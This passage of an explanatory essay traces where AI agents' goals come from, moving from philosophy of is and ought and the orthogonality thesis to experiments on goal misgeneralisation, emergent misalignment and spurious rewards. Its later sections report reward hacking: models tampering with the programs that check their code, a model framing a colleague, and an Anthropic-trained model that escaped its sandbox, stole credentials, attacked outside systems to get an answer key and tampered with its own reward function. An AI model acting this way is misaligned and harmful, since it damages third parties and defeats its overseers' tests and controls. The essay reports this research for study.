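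Charles Pigden replied in 1989 that the validity of Prior's inference doesn't depend on the "ought" in its conclusion, since the inference would still be valid if we replaced "ought to be shot" with "are hedgehogs". We also can't validly derive anything substantial about hedgehogs from premises that don't mention them, so he saw nothing special about morality here.

Greg Restall and Gillian Russell proved a more general result in *Barriers to Implication* (2010). In simplified form, each possible situation is described by a pair (w, n), where w covers all the facts and n all the norms. A sentence is descriptive if changing n never changes whether it is true. It is normative if, wherever it is true, some change to n alone would make it false. Then no consistent set of descriptive premises entails a normative conclusion.

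In any situation where the premises are true, the conclusion is either already false or can be made false by changing n. Changing n leaves the premises true, because they don't depend on it. The premises can therefore be true while the conclusion is false, so they don't entail it.

Prior's sentence is neither descriptive nor normative by these definitions. It isn't normative because no change in the norms can make it false where tea-drinking is common, and it isn't descriptive because its truth depends entirely on the norms where tea-drinking is rare. The theorem avoids his counterexample by not covering mixed sentences like this one, but that also excludes many everyday moral rules. For example, "If she promised, she ought to pay", read as "Either she didn't promise or she ought to pay", is true of anyone who made no promise, whatever the norms are.

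The barrier theorem resembles the data-processing inequality, according to which processing alone cannot add information about a target. Both arguments hold the starting material fixed, vary the target, and show that the result can't track the target's changes. They reach the same conclusion if an agent regards facts and norms as statistically independent, since no fact then gives it any information about what it ought to do. Mutual information also handles Prior's sentence well. Someone who knows that tea-drinking is common is already certain that the sentence is true, so it gives them no information about how to treat New Zealanders.

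The likeness ends once facts and norms are correlated. Suppose our agent believes that a teacher's habits reflect the correct second digit nine times out of ten. It then gets as much information about what it ought to pursue from watching the teacher as from the judge who was wrong one time in ten, although nothing it sees entails any "ought". This is possible because the agent already believed, before it started watching, that the teacher's habits were linked to norms.

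A barrier to entailment also doesn't limit how many "ought" statements an agent can derive once it has a suitable normative premise. From "I ought to follow the instructions in the letter" and facts about the letter, it could derive enough of them to fill a book. The theorem is about which statements follow from others, so it doesn't restrict what an agent can come to want. An agent could, for example, pick a goal by tossing coins, without inferring it from anything.

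### Intelligence and final goals

In the study of artificial intelligence, the same dispute is usually about the orthogonality thesis, Bostrom's name for the claim that an agent of almost any intelligence could in principle have almost any final goal. By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. He allows a few exceptions, such as a very simple agent without enough memory for a complicated goal.

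The thesis fits well with Hume's view, but Bostrom argues that it doesn't depend on that view. Even if some beliefs do motivate people by themselves, a highly intelligent agent might never form those beliefs, or might have other desires strong enough to override them. Bostrom responds similarly to Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about his future pain except when it will fall on a Tuesday. Parfit considers this preference irrational. Bostrom doesn't dispute that, but points out that the man could still be excellent at planning.

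Armstrong defends a narrower version in *General purpose intelligence*. It covers only goals that are simple enough to use and don't refer to the agent's own intelligence, which excludes an agent that wants to be an idiot. He mainly argues against the idea that all superintelligent systems would converge on a few goals. If they did, he argues, a person who tried to build a superintelligence with some other goal would fail, even if she knew about the convergence and did everything she could to prevent it. Nobody could build an oracle, a system that accurately answers questions about the world, either. Anyone who had one could connect it to a less intelligent agent with an arbitrary goal, and that agent could choose its actions by asking the oracle what each would lead to.

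Another of Armstrong's arguments is weaker than he first thought. It used AIXI, a theoretical agent with unlimited computing power, as a planner that would work with any utility function. He later accepted a commenter's correction that AIXI maximises a reward signal it receives through its senses, and that giving it a goal about the outside world would require major changes.

Neither version of the thesis shows that an agent's goal stays the same when it reasons. Armstrong says he is describing which agents can exist, not how they change. Even if an intelligent agent could exist for every possible goal, some of these agents could abandon their goals after reading philosophy.

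One commenter on Armstrong's essay suggested that an agent may be unable to improve itself beyond a certain point without philosophical ability, and that the same ability may lead it to reject arbitrary goals until only one is left. Armstrong asked why philosophical ability should do this when nobody expects mathematical ability to. Another commenter observed that an agent with a definite goal would not serve that goal by making it less arbitrary. The first commenter replied that humans may not have goals in such a strict sense, only tendencies and unclear values, and that philosophy might be how creatures like us acquire real goals. This reply has some force, because the argument that agents preserve their goals assumes they have a definite goal by which to judge a change, and many people don't seem to have one.

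### What a mind must already do

Yudkowsky's 2008 post *Ghosts in the Machine* responds to people who expect that an AI able to edit its own code would remove whatever constraints its programmers gave it. He argues that any decision to remove them must result from the original code, together with whatever responses to sensory data the programmers built in, because there is no inner person who receives the code as instructions and might refuse them. He adds that a program can still exceed its programmers' skill. Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, relied entirely on its programmers' code and found moves that they could not have found.

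The post shows that a new goal must have a cause, but this does not rule out any ordinary source of goal content. Programmers may even write code that adopts a new final goal under conditions they did not foresee.

*Created Already In Motion*, from the same series, comes closer to Hume. It begins with Lewis Carroll's dialogue in which a Tortoise accepts A and B, and accepts that together they imply Z, but won't accept Z. Achilles keeps adding premises stating that Z follows, and the Tortoise accepts each one without drawing the conclusion. The Tortoise has the premises it needs but lacks the habit of drawing conclusions from them, which Yudkowsky calls a dynamic.

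He then invents the word "fuzzle". A mind may believe that pulling a toddler off the train tracks is fuzzle, and that there is a toddler on the tracks. It will do nothing unless it also has a dynamic that turns plans it considers fuzzle into actions. Believing that it would be fuzzle to have such a dynamic doesn't help unless the mind already tends to rewrite itself in ways it considers fuzzle. A dynamic is a process that takes place in the mind, so the mind doesn't have to accept it first. This answers a commenter's suggestion that the Tortoise could demand a second dynamic to run the first, and so on without end.

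This supports Hume's claim that some motive must come before reasoning, though it shows little about how much content that motive must have. A dynamic that makes an agent pursue whatever it concludes is fuzzle could take very few bits to specify, and the rest of the goal's content could come from the reasoning and observations that determine what is fuzzle. Korsgaard's capacity to be moved by reason would be a dynamic of this kind. She and Yudkowsky can agree that reasoning would not move an agent without it. They disagree about whether every rational agent has it, and Yudkowsky's engineering point gives no reason to expect that a skilled planner would have it.

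### Petersen's argument from complex goals

Petersen tries to argue from learning to ethics using premises that Bostrom mostly accepts. He starts with the instruction to maximise paperclips, which leaves open whether to count staples, clips 20 nanometres long, clips so flimsy that they snap when used, or clips made when there is no paper left to hold. No programmer could settle all such questions in advance, so an agent with a goal this complex must learn what its goal is.

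To escape Hume's dilemma, Petersen proposes that the agent learns by seeking coherence among its beliefs and possible goals. He considers coherence substantial enough to guide reasoning but too formal to be a goal itself. For example, an agent whose goal both requires and forbids tiny paperclips has to change that goal.

The argument next holds that a coherent plan requires an agent to cooperate with its future selves. But software can be copied, split and merged, so an agent cannot sharply distinguish its future selves from its descendants. Petersen then adds a step of his own, extending this reasoning to the agent's past. The agent will see that it continues its designers' plans, just as its successors will continue its own. To work out its real goal, it will ask why the designers wanted paperclips, and will settle on making useful ones. Since no sharp line separates the designers' goals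 from other people's, it will end up seeking coherence among everyone's goals, which Petersen thinks is more or less what ethical reasoning is.

The backward step is the weakest. An agent can fully understand why its designers wanted paperclips without giving weight to their reasons, just as people understand that a taste for sweet food evolved because such food provided energy, and still drink diet soda. For that understanding to change its goal, the agent must already be disposed to treat the designers' purposes as relevant to its own.

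Requiring coherence also narrows the possible goals, but not necessarily to the right ones. Suppose coherence requires the last two digits of our agent's goal to match. Of the four goals that begin with 1, only 100 and 111 remain, so the agent's goal gains one bit of content. But if all four were equally likely to be the target, an agent that picks one of these two still has a 1/4 chance of being right. If the target was 101, the coherence requirement has ruled it out. Petersen himself mentions the philosopher Allan Gibbard's objection to Korsgaard, that a Caligula who seeks to maximise suffering could be thoroughly coherent.

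Where the argument succeeds, the new content comes mainly from people, whose goals the agent learns by observation. The agent takes those goals into account because it follows the rule of coherence, which is part of its starting program whether or not we call it a goal. Petersen puts the chance that superintelligent systems would automatically be ethical at about 30%. He also exempts systems whose goals are simple enough to write down exactly, such as making as many clips as possible of one precisely specified alloy, shape and size.

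### Whether there is a moral truth to find

Scrooge's new end has new content on all of these accounts. Whether reasoning could lead him to the right end depends on whether a right end exists and on what he knows about it at the start.

If there is no moral truth, a person's values can't become more or less accurate when they change through reflection. She can still judge the change by her earlier values or by her later ones, but she may reach different conclusions.

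Some philosophers hold that moral truth exists but depends on our attitudes. Sharon Street argues that moral facts are whatever a certain procedure would construct from the moral attitudes people actually have. Dale and Saad (2024), in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, compare this to etiquette, which would have been different if our attitudes had been different. On this view, those attitudes and the procedure together determine the moral facts, so someone who knows both needs no further information to work them out.

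If moral truth is independent of what anyone thinks, the origin of our starting values becomes crucial. Dale and Saad describe a person who believes that baobab trees are native to Australia, then discovers that someone gave her a pill designed to make her believe this. The belief could still be true, but only by luck, and she no longer has a good reason to hold it. Proponents of evolutionary debunking arguments compare natural selection to the pill. They claim that selection favoured values that helped our ancestors reproduce, whether or not those values were correct.

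Such arguments can be global or local. A global argument undermines all our moral values, leaving reflection no reliable starting point. A local one undermines only some, and we can use the others to correct them. Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer, for example, argue that evolution undermines egoism but not impartial concern for everyone's good. Dale and Saad call all these arguments extremely controversial and consider the global ones the least plausible, since it may be more reasonable to reject an argument than to give up most of what one believes.

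The table applies these views to the running example, in which eight goals are equally likely to be the right one.

| How the agent's starting state relates to moral truth | Bits it starts with | Best chance of reaching the right goal by reasoning alone |
|---|---|---|
| Its values arose independently of moral truth | 0 | 1/8 |
| Its first digit reflects moral truth | 1 | 1/4 |
| All three digits do, but it must decode two of them | 3 | 1 |
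| Its own attitudes, which it can examine, determine moral truth | 3 | 1 |
| There is no moral truth | Undefined | Undefined |

Moral truth might also be like arithmetic, derivable from principles that any intelligent agent can discover. An agent with enough time would then need no further information, just as a chess program needs only the rules to find the best move. But the agent would also have to care about the result. Bostrom allows that moral facts might motivate anyone who fully comprehends them, but says that a system could be superb at planning and still lack whatever faculty full comprehension requires.

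A designer could try to avoid this problem by telling the agent to follow whichever moral theory is true. Dale and Saad point out that a global debunking argument would also undermine that choice, because deciding to defer to the true theory is itself a moral judgment. Even if the choice is right, the agent still has to find out what the true theory recommends. If its starting state and everything it observes are independent of moral truth, it will aim to follow the true theory but have a one in eight chance of picking it.

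## Goals that training produces and nobody wrote down

In most of the cases so far, someone could point to the place that held the agent's goal, such as three digits, a utility function, or the scoring rule in AlphaZero's program. Most trained neural networks have no such place. A network is a long list of numbers, and its designers write the procedure that adjusts the numbers, not the numbers. If the finished network behaves as though it has a goal, that goal may differ from anything its designers wrote.

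### Training as a search over networks

Training usually starts from random parameters, the adjustable numbers in the network. A loss function measures how bad the network's output is on a set of examples. The gradient gives the rate at which the loss would rise if each parameter increased slightly, so training moves every parameter a small step the other way:

θ ← θ − η∇L(θ).

Here θ stands for all the parameters, L for the loss and η for the step size. Each step proposes a network close to the last one, and the examples and the loss function serve as the evaluator. In reinforcement learning, the network acts in an environment, and training raises the probability of the actions that led to more reward.

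The evaluator responds only to what the network does in training. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, point out that two sets of parameters can both do well during training but behave differently in other situations. Which set training reaches depends on random effects, such as the starting parameters, and on the network's inductive biases (its built-in tendency toward some solutions over others).

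For example, suppose a network with two parameters, a and b, predicts the reward at each spot in a video game as ac + be, where c is 1 if there is a coin at that spot and e is 1 if the spot is the right-hand end of the level. In every training level the coin is at the right-hand end and the reward there is 1, so any a and b that add up to 1 fit the data perfectly. Which pair training produces depends on where the parameters start. They always have the same gradient, so training changes both by the same amount. If both start at 0, they both end at 0.5. If a starts at 0.8 and b at 0, they end at 0.9 and 0.1.

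Suppose the end wall fills so much of the screen that e is 3 instead of 1. The gradient for b is then three times as large, and training from 0 ends at a = 0.1 and b = 0.3. The prediction is still perfect in training, since 0.1 + 3 × 0.3 = 1. But in a new level with the coin elsewhere, the coin's spot scores 0.1 and the right-hand end scores 0.9, so an agent that heads for the highest score will ignore the coin. Adding a few such levels to the training data would fix the problem, because only a = 1 and b = 0 fits both kinds of level.

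### Learned optimisers

Training might also produce a network that runs its own search. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues gave the first full statement of this possibility in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019), though people had discussed it informally since at least 2016. They call a system an optimiser if it searches through possible plans or outputs for ones that score well on an objective represented inside it.

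If training produces a network that is itself an optimiser, there are two optimisers. The training procedure, called the base optimiser, selects networks by a base objective that the programmers write, such as reward. The network, called a mesa-optimiser, selects actions by its own mesa-objective, which the programmers did not write.

Hubinger and colleagues describe a maze agent that gets a reward for reaching a door, and every door in training is red. "Reach a door" and "reach something red" earn the same reward in these mazes, so training can produce either objective. Once training ends, the base objective no longer affects what the agent does. If the agent then enters a maze with blue doors and red objects other than doors, its learned objective determines where it goes. Hubinger and colleagues compare this to how natural selection produced human drives.

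This argument was largely theoretical, and Hubinger and colleagues described the conditions that lead to learned optimisers as very poorly understood. The experiments that followed tested whether agents would pursue unintended goals, but mostly did not determine whether the agents did any internal search.

### The coin at the end of the level

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) reported the first experimental demonstrations in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. One used CoinRun, a video game in which an agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The only reward is 10 for reaching the coin. A program generates the levels, so the agent can't succeed by memorising a few of them.

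In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall. In testing, the researchers put it in random places. The agent still avoided obstacles skilfully, but it usually ignored the coin and ran to the end. Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation, because the agent kept its abilities in the new levels but used them to pursue the wrong goal.

An agent that ignores the coin can still run into it. In a later version of the experiment, *CoinRun* (2023), an agent trained on 100,000 levels got the coin in 59.13% of test levels. A baseline agent, used to estimate how often this happens by accident, got it in 55.50%. The trained agent might have done slightly better only because it was better at staying alive.

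Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin randomly in just 2% of the training levels greatly improved the agent's behaviour, which is roughly what we would expect from the two-parameter network. They also tested what the agent was pursuing by letting it walk through the end wall. It kept going right in all 114 trials in which it reached the wall.

Goal misgeneralisation can also occur when the training data do distinguish between the goals. In a game that Shah and colleagues designed, an agent gains 1 point for each apple and loses 1 point when a monster catches it. It can also collect shields, which destroy monsters but earn no points. In training, each game lasted 25 steps, and monsters were almost always present. In games of 200 steps, the trained agent often destroyed all the monsters and then kept collecting shields at the expense of apples. Training had rewarded apples but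 not shields, but an agent that overvalued shields could still do well in short games. Agents trained on games of 100 steps, which included periods without monsters, did not make this mistake.

### Seeds, order and built-in preferences

We can measure how much of a goal comes from chance by fixing the data, the network design and the training code, then training repeatedly with different random seeds. The entropy of the resulting goals is the number of bits chance supplies. If half the CoinRun agents went for the coin and half for the right-hand end of the level, chance would supply 1 bit. If nine in ten went for the right-hand end, it would supply 0.47 bits. If they all did, it would supply none, and the network's built-in biases must have determined whatever the data did not.

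Langosco and colleagues found the same behaviour across several seeds, so chance seems to have played little part in their experiments. This bears on counting arguments. Barnett and Gillen (2024), in *Without Fundamental Advances, Misalignment and Catastrophe Are the Default Outcomes*, argue that behaviour in training leaves many aspects of an AI's goal open, so we should not expect it to pursue the specific goal we want. The CoinRun results show that the number of goals that fit the data is a poor guide to how likely each one is, since training can reach the same one repeatedly. That is little comfort, because the goal it reached was one the designers did not want.

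The order of training can also matter. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 108 maze agents to reach objects that varied in shape and colour. Twelve agents were trained on one goal object, and the other 96 were trained first on one object and then on another. Brown and Young tested every agent in mazes with two objects and recorded which one it reached first.

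After the second stage of training, the agents still valued features of their first goal, even if the second goal lacked them. If the two goals shared a feature, the agents valued it more, and they valued the new feature in the second goal much less than they otherwise would have. Reversing the order of the two goals could therefore change an agent's final preferences significantly.

The two-parameter network helps explain this. Suppose a first stage of training has set a = 1, and the second stage rewards an object that has both the old feature and a new one. The network already predicts the reward perfectly from the old feature, so the gradient is zero and the new feature gains no weight.

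Built-in preferences also vary from one experiment to another. Brown and Young's agents relied more on shape than on colour. But Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line, then made it choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time, favouring colour over shape. Knowing that an agent is a neural network is therefore not enough to predict which features it will pursue.

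Seeds visibly affect language models that undergo fine-tuning, a further round of training on a smaller set of examples. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) repeated each fine-tuning run with five seeds. In the most extreme case, a model's harmfulness score ranged from 0.73 to 0.82 across seeds. Every run made the model more harmful than before, so the seed affected only the size of the increase.

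*Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) found a similar pattern for cognitive biases. Some biases almost vanished with one seed and were strong with another, but biases averaged over three seeds closely matched those of the original fine-tuned model. A bias is not a goal, but the result suggests that a single training run is weak evidence about what a procedure tends to produce.

### Emergent misalignment

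In 2025 Betley and colleagues reported a much broader change in a language model. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, each with an answer that contained a security flaw. The model then began to praise dictators and recommend crimes in reply to questions unrelated to code. The researchers called this emergent misalignment.

The model gave misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight questions the researchers had selected, and 6% of the time on 48 questions they had fixed in advance. Models trained on secure code did not change in this way. The effect also largely disappeared when the user requested the flawed code for a security course, although the code was the same. The effect apparently depended on what the code implied about its writer.

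*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) reproduced the effect and extended it to bad advice on subjects such as health, law and car maintenance. Training GPT-4o on incorrect advice about any of these subjects made it broadly misaligned with all three seeds tested, while training it on correct advice did not. Subtly wrong advice had a slightly stronger effect than obviously wrong advice. A version of the model without safety training changed about as much, so losing safety training cannot be the whole explanation.

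The effect is less consistent in other models. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, reproduced it in GPT-4o and fine-tuned 12 open models on insecure code with two seeds each. With both seeds, only two models, each with more than 200 billion parameters, became statistically significantly more misaligned than versions trained on secure code. Three others did so with one seed, but this is weak evidence for the role of chance because a significant result with only one seed does not show that the two seeds had different effects. Llama-3.1-70B, for example, was 2.06 points worse than its secure counterpart on a ten-point scale with one seed and 0.99 points worse with the other, and only the larger gap was significant.

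Misalignment also appeared late in training. In the runs that showed it, the models had learned an average of 93% of the coding task by the last saved version without significant misalignment. Stopping earlier is therefore a precaution that sacrifices little of what the model learns about the task. In the earlier accounting, the number of training steps is a source of goal content, but choosing it supplies at most 3 bits, because each run has only about eight saved versions.

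### Characters the model already had

Fine-tuning on a narrow task may change a model so broadly because it brings out a character the model could already imitate. In pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, a language model learns to predict huge amounts of text by people and fictional characters of every kind. Fine-tuning on bad advice might then make the model more likely to write as someone who gives bad advice and is malicious in other ways too.

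Selecting an existing character would require much less information than building a malicious one from nothing. If a model can imitate 1,000 characters, to use an invented number, selecting one takes only about 10 bits. The same reasoning helps explain another result from Wang and colleagues. They trained o3-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, by reinforcement learning and rewarded incorrect answers. The model received only a score for each answer and no examples of misaligned text, but it still became misaligned. Wang and colleagues concluded that broad misalignment is easy to specify and may rely on a representation that the model already has. In its written reasoning, the model sometimes referred to a "bad boy" persona.

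They also looked for the representation directly, using a sparse autoencoder to break GPT-4o's internal activity into 2.1 million features. They compared the model before and after fine-tuning and identified ten features that strongly controlled misalignment. They called the strongest one the toxic persona. Increasing its activity made the original model misaligned, and reducing it in the misaligned models suppressed their misalignment.

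Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, ran a more direct test on a 14-billion-parameter model. Before any fine-tuning on bad data, he had the model read identical responses twice, once with an instruction describing the speaker as reckless and once as careful. From the differences in the model's internal activity, he extracted a small set of directions that represented the kind of speaker. Removing these directions from the model's activity throughout fine-tuning cut the rate of misaligned answers from 27.7% to 0.0%, while removing random directions had no effect. Adding them to the original model produced misaligned answers up to 45.4% of the time.

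These results are strong evidence that the directions play a causal role, but they come from one model. Removing the directions also stopped the model from learning the narrow behaviour, so the removal may have prevented misalignment partly by preventing learning. One of the original controls also failed in this model. The model gave misaligned answers 1.8% to 5.2% of the time after training on insecure code, and 4.5% to 8.0% of the time after training on the same code with an educational purpose.

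Nadaf extracted the directions from a model that had already learned to follow instructions, so his experiment can't show whether they came from pretraining. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, searched for their origin in a million web documents from an open pretraining collection. The documents most closely linked to the relevant features were often stories about villains and domination. But Vetter and colleagues found that text on such subjects alone is not enough to cause emergent misalignment, and the structure of the responses or the phrasing typical of language models also matters.

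The network's built-in tendencies could explain why fine-tuning changes the model's whole character when a narrower change would fit the data. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) cite earlier evidence that training reaches the general solution more easily than the narrow one. They tried different schedules for the size of the training steps, but none produced a model that fitted the bad data equally well and stayed clearly better aligned. The models' internal activity before fine-tuning also predicted 20% to 50% of the variation in alignment scores across questions afterwards. The rest is left to the fine-tuning data, chance and anything the measurements missed.

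Emergent misalignment may have other explanations. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) proposes that fine-tuning also damages a model's ability to keep characters distinct, so some of its bad answers may come from confusion rather than from a consistent villainous character. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) argues that the misalignment is brittle and may partly reflect the format of the data and the choice of test questions. In its experiments, a few good examples seemed to reverse the misalignment almost at once, but this recovery depended on superficial properties of the data.

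The brittleness objection is a good reason to distrust precise rates, but it fits less well with how similar the results of different training data can be. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) put 168 unrelated questions to models trained on bad medical advice, bad financial advice and advice on dangerous sports. The models gave misaligned answers 26.8%, 34.5% and 27.3% of the time, respectively.

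### Training that rewards cheating

In these experiments, researchers supplied or rewarded bad answers on purpose. Reward hacking, in which a model earns reward by exploiting a flaw in a test, can have similar effects by accident. For instance, a model might tamper with the program that checks its code. In 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported that models that had learned to cheat on coding tasks also showed misaligned behavior in unrelated tests.

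Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026), in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, repeated the experiment at the UK AI Security Institute with four open models. They gave the models programming problems with three known loopholes. In one version, they described the loopholes in the instructions and asked the models not to use them. In another, they first trained the models on about 70,000 artificial documents that described the loopholes.

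The models usually learned to cheat, but broad misalignment was inconsistent. It was most common in a test of whether a model would frame a colleague. One of the smaller models framed the colleague 65% of the time with one seed and 39% with another, but gave misaligned answers to Betley and colleagues' questions only 2.5% and 3.5% of the time. In two of the four models, the documents increased misalignment before the models had received any reward for cheating, so some of the change came from text about cheating rather than from the evaluator.

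Qi, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic tried the experiment on a much larger scale in *Training a misaligned reward seeker* (2026). They trained a model the size of Claude Opus in 80 environments they knew were hackable. In simulated tests of hacking skills, the resulting model, Hacker-Opus, broke out of its restricted environment, stole credentials and attacked other organisations' systems to get the answer key, even after describing the systems as real. The model never made such attacks before this training, so the training almost certainly caused the change.

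But Hacker-Opus appeared aligned when there was no obvious grader and no way to earn reward by misbehaving. The researchers found no evidence that it tried to preserve itself, sabotage research or gain reward beyond the current task. They tentatively concluded that reward hacking in training could plausibly have contributed to recent real-world cyberattacks by AI agents.

### Where the content came from

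The finished network depends only on the network design, the training procedure, the starting parameters, the data, the evaluator and the random numbers used in training. Everything in its goal must therefore come from these sources, but it is difficult to determine what each one contributed.

| Case | Data and evaluator | Built-in preferences and earlier training | Chance | Unassigned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
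| CoinRun agent | Made the coin and the right-hand end equally good | Favoured going right | Little, since seeds agreed | What makes going right easier to learn |
| Agents trained on two objects | Supplied the objects and their order | Favoured some features over others | Not separated out | Why the favoured features differ between experiments |
| Models trained on bad code or advice | Selected a kind of character | Probably supplied most of the character | Affected how strongly it showed | Which texts shaped the character |
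| Hacker-Opus | Rewarded cheating | Supplied hacking skills and an understanding of graders | Unknown from one model | What the model had already learned about cheating |

None of the designers intended these goals, but the goals could still have been in the inputs. The CoinRun designers put the coin at the right-hand end of every training level, so "go right" was one of the rules that fitted their data. GPT-4o's developers did not want it to sound like a villain, but they trained it on text that included villains.

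An agent can also fail to use information that would identify the intended goal. Shah and colleagues describe an agent that learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order by following an expert. When they replaced the expert with a guide that visited the spheres in the wrong order, the agent kept following it, although it could observe that it was losing points. An observer could have inferred from those losses that following the guide was no longer the right goal.

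The same distinction applies to rewards. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) trained simulated mice in mazes and never used the unintended goal as a reward, but some agents pursued it anyway. That goal's content came from the layout of the training mazes and the kinds of solutions the networks tended to learn.

To attribute the goal content to its sources more precisely, researchers would have to change one source at a time and repeat the training. This is practical for a maze agent, or when the source is a seed or a small fine-tuning dataset. It is far harder for pretraining, because removing every story about a villain and retraining a large model would be very expensive. The sources also interact, as the coded note and the coin did in the earlier example. Bad advice can only select a malicious character if the model has already learned one, so some of the content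 has no single source.

### Whether these systems have goals at all

This use of the word "goal" may seem loose. Hubinger and colleagues give the example of a bottle cap, which keeps water in a bottle but doesn't try to. We could describe any object as having the goal of doing what it does, but the description would add no information. Shah and colleagues count a network as having a goal if its behaviour in some setting amounts to achieving it, even if the network does not represent the goal internally. An agent that moves right whenever it can would meet this definition in CoinRun.

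A goal is a more useful description if it predicts behaviour in new situations. Brown and Young gave each object a score for each agent and assumed noisy rationality, the same rule as in the tea and coffee example. They fitted the scores to three quarters of the pairs of objects, then correctly predicted which object the agent would choose more often in 89.73% of the remaining pairs. This could not have happened if the agents had preferred A to B, B to C and C to A in most cases, because no set of scores can represent such a cycle. Training had not required consistent preferences, since the agents in this part of the study had only seen one object at a time. The result shows that the agents ranked the objects fairly consistently, but not that they planned how to reach them.

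Langosco and colleagues proposed a test that estimates whether a path through a maze came from an agent pursuing some reward or a device following a fixed rule. The test gave a probability of 0.9999 that an agent produced a path to the place where the goal used to be, and about 0.07 for a path that got stuck. But the researchers constructed these paths to check the test, so the result doesn't show that any trained network is an agent. The test also becomes impractical in large environments.

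Other results suggest that a network may have no single goal. One part of the CoinRun agent chose actions, and another estimated how good each situation was. The estimates were highest for positions next to the end wall, but when the agent could walk through the wall, the part that chose actions kept moving the agent right, past those positions.

*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) uses a stricter notion, an internally represented goal, which can be an explicit model of reward or a learned representation that plays a similar role. This notion matters for prediction because an agent that plans with a faulty model of reward gets better at pursuing the wrong outcome as it learns more about the world.

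The persona features are internal representations that affect behaviour, but a persona is not the same as a final goal. If a model says in one answer out of five that it would like to rule the world, those answers show what it tends to write. They don't show that it would choose its actions to bring this about.

Hacker-Opus is a stronger candidate, because it carried out long sequences of actions and its written reasoning often showed a strong desire for a high score. Qi and colleagues also found that it was willing to tamper with its own reward function, which would raise its score without completing the task. This suggests that it did not seek the score only as a means to completing the task.

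## Training on random rewards, unrelated data and self-written updates

Hacker-Opus learned to cheat because cheating earned reward. Some language models have become better at mathematics after training that rewarded their answers at random. Others have developed a preference for wolves after training on lists of numbers, or improved by training on their own answers. These results seem to conflict with the data-processing inequality, because the models appear to have gained information that nobody gave them. To check whether they do, we have to list every input to the training, including the starting model.

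### Rewards set by coin tosses

Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a language model specialised in mathematics, with a common form of reinforcement learning called GRPO. For each problem the model writes a group of answers, and each answer gets a reward r of 1 or 0. GRPO then calculates each answer's advantage,

A = (r − mean of the group) / (standard deviation of the group),

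and makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and the rest less likely. If four answers get rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 1, their advantages are 1, −1, −1 and 1.

Normally a reward of 1 means the answer is correct. Shao and colleagues also tried other reward rules and measured the results on MATH-500, a standard set of 500 math problems. The model scored 49.4% before training.

| Which answers earned a reward | Gain on MATH-500 (percentage points) |
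|---|---|
| Correct answers | 29.1 |
| Answers that matched the starting model's most common answer | 27.1 |
| Answers that matched a label known to be wrong | 24.1 |
| Each answer with probability 1/2, whatever it said | 21.4 |
| Answers with something written in the box for the final result | 13.8 |

The random rewards contained no information about which answers were right. Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, prove this in the form

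I(R; C | H, X) = 0,

where R is the reward, C is whether the answer is correct, H is the training so far and X is the problem. They also show that swapping the answer key for any other key would leave the probability of every possible course of training unchanged, because nothing in the training uses the key.

It follows that some improvements are impossible. Suppose that after training ended, someone wrote the answer key to a set of yes-or-no questions by tossing a coin for each one. However long the model had trained on random rewards, its expected score would be 50%. An average score reliably above that would conflict with the theorem.

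MATH-500 is different because each problem determines its answer. As Mao and colleagues point out, the answer has zero entropy once we know the problem, so training cannot add Shannon information about it. Training can only make the answer easier for the model to reach, which is the same kind of gain that AlphaZero made.

### A habit the model already had

Before training, 65% of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's answers to MATH-500 contained Python code. The model couldn't run the code, so it predicted the output itself. It was right 60.9% of the time when it wrote code and 28.0% when it didn't. Training on random rewards eventually raised the share of answers with code to 95.6%. If accuracy with and without code had stayed the same, this increase alone would have raised the overall score by about 10 percentage points.

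Shao and colleagues got an even larger gain, 15.0 points, without any training, by making the model begin every answer with "Let's solve this using Python". The network could already reason in code, and choosing between two habits takes at most 1 bit, so a large part of the improvement required very little information.

The same opening sentence cut the score of Llama3.1-8B-Instruct, from another model family, from 36.8% to 15.2%. Models from the Llama and OLMo2 families also improved little or got worse when trained with random rewards. Shao and colleagues attribute the difference between families to what each learned in pretraining.

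Random rewards would not by themselves favour the better habit. Suppose they push the share of answers with code up and down without bias until the model uses only one style. A model that starts at 65% code would end up using only code in 65% of runs and no code in the other 35%. If its accuracy in each style didn't change, its final score would average 49.4% across runs, the same as its starting score. An improvement on average therefore requires something else that favours code.

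Shao and colleagues proposed that this bias comes from clipping, a part of GRPO that limits how far one round of training can change a token's probability, typically to between 0.8 and 1.2 times its old value. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with two tokens. A token with probability 0.5 has limits of 0.4 and 0.6, and its probability can pass either one. A token with probability 0.85 has an upper limit of 1.02, which no probability can reach. With random rewards, clipping on average raises a token's probability if it has fallen below the lower limit and reduces it if it has risen above the upper one. Clipping can therefore only raise the probability of the likely token, so training strengthens what the model already tends to do. When Shao and colleagues turned clipping off, the improvement was no longer reliable, though some runs still improved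 by chance.

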